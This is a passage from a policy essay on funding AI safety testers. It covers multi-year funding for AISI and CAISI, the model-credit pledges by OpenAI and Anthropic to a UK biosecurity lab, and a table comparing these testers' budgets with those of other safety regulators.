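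Multi-year funding is the mildest reform and probably the most useful for keeping staff. AISI already has a four-year settlement, so it has to justify its value less often than CAISI does. Congress gives the Indian Health Service part of its money a year in advance, which helps clinics stay open if the next budget is late. The 2026 law included $5.31 billion for fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. Doing the same for CAISI would cost very little. If Congress misses the 11 December deadline, federal agencies will face their third lapse in funding in a year, and testers with offers from AI companies may leave.

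But secure funding can also let an agency do poor work for longer. A four-year settlement could include a published review after two years, in which reviewers check a sample of the flaws AISI had reported and what developers did about them. This would be a reasonable condition for secure funding, and much easier to meet than a requirement to prove that AISI had prevented harm.

### Model credits for the AI Biosecurity Lab

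In October 2026 Britain accepted a large contribution from AI companies without imposing a levy. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced an independent, non-profit laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government is contributing £100 million. OpenAI pledged £100 million in computing, model credits and access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic pledged up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support.

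On paper, OpenAI and Anthropic are providing up to two-thirds of the lab's £300 million, but none of their contribution is cash (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). They are giving credits, which let the lab use their models up to a stated value but can't pay a virologist or buy a freezer. If a company charges more for a model than it spends running it, the credits cost it less than their face value. For example, if running the models cost OpenAI a third of what it charges, its £100 million pledge would cost it about £33 million. To the lab, the credits are worth whatever it would otherwise have spent on the same models, which may be far less than £100 million.

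The access could be more valuable than the credits. Developers block much biological work on their public models because it might help someone make a weapon, so even a laboratory with a large budget could be unable to use the best models for it. Only the developers can lift those restrictions, which makes help in kind more useful than money for this purpose.

Both companies have a strong interest in how Britain tests and regulates AI. The conflict of interest is milder than if they had given the same help to AISI, because the lab will not judge their models. But the government that accepted the pledges also decides whether AISI gets legal powers over the two companies, and ministers may hesitate to offend firms that can withdraw their support. Anthropic pledged "up to" £100 million, which leaves it a good deal of discretion over how much to give. The lab will also train its scientists to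 use the donors' models, and may find it expensive to switch later.

There is no public evidence that the pledges have affected policy. Ministers were already declining to give AISI statutory powers in July 2025, well before the lab existed, so the pledges cannot have caused that position, though they might help explain why it lasts. A levy would leave less room for companies to gain influence, because Parliament would set the amount, every large developer would pay, and no company could ask for anything in return or stop paying if it was unhappy.

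Since the government has accepted the pledges, it could at least publish their terms, especially how long the companies have committed for, who can end the arrangement, and whether the companies will see the lab's results before anyone else. The lab should also keep enough cash to buy a rival's model when it is better. Ingham (2026), in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, reports a further £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures, which does not depend on the companies.

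### What the regulators' budgets can and cannot show

People who want more money for AI testing often compare it with older kinds of safety work. When Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 other experts called for stronger AI oversight in the journal *Science* in May 2024, the accompanying press release compared the US AI Safety Institute's $10 million budget with the FDA's $6.7 billion. Most of that gap reflects differences in the work the two agencies do.

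The FDA has to decide on every new drug, inspect factories around the world, and oversee most of the American food supply. The NRC keeps inspectors permanently at each nuclear plant. A licensing agency also needs lawyers, because companies challenge its decisions. It has to handle every application, while a research body can limit itself to a few important models.

| Body | Main work | Approximate yearly budget | Who pays |
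|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Voluntary tests and research | $10 million | Taxpayers |
| Chemical Safety Board | Investigates and recommends | $14 million | Taxpayers |
| AISI | Voluntary tests and research | £66 million | Taxpayers |
| National Transportation Safety Board | Investigates and recommends | $140 million | Taxpayers |
| NRC | Licenses and inspects | $944 million | Mostly licence holders |
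| FDA | Approves, inspects and monitors | $7 billion | Taxpayers and companies |

The first four bodies are the fairest comparison. CAISI is the smallest of them, though not unreasonably small, and AISI is well funded. The transport board's budget is ten times the chemical board's, although neither can regulate anyone. The transport board investigates far more accidents, and passengers notice air crashes. Neither board's budget is based on an estimate of the harm it prevents.

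The larger budgets become relevant if a government gives its testers more power. The House bill would make CAISI permanent without giving it any power to regulate, so a budget near those in the top half of the table's first four rows would be a sensible guide. If Parliament let AISI or another body block the release of dangerous models, that body would have to examine every model the law covered, meet deadlines, hear appeals and check that companies had made the required changes. It would need far less than the NRC's $944 million because there are only a handful of large developers, but £66 million would probably not be enough.
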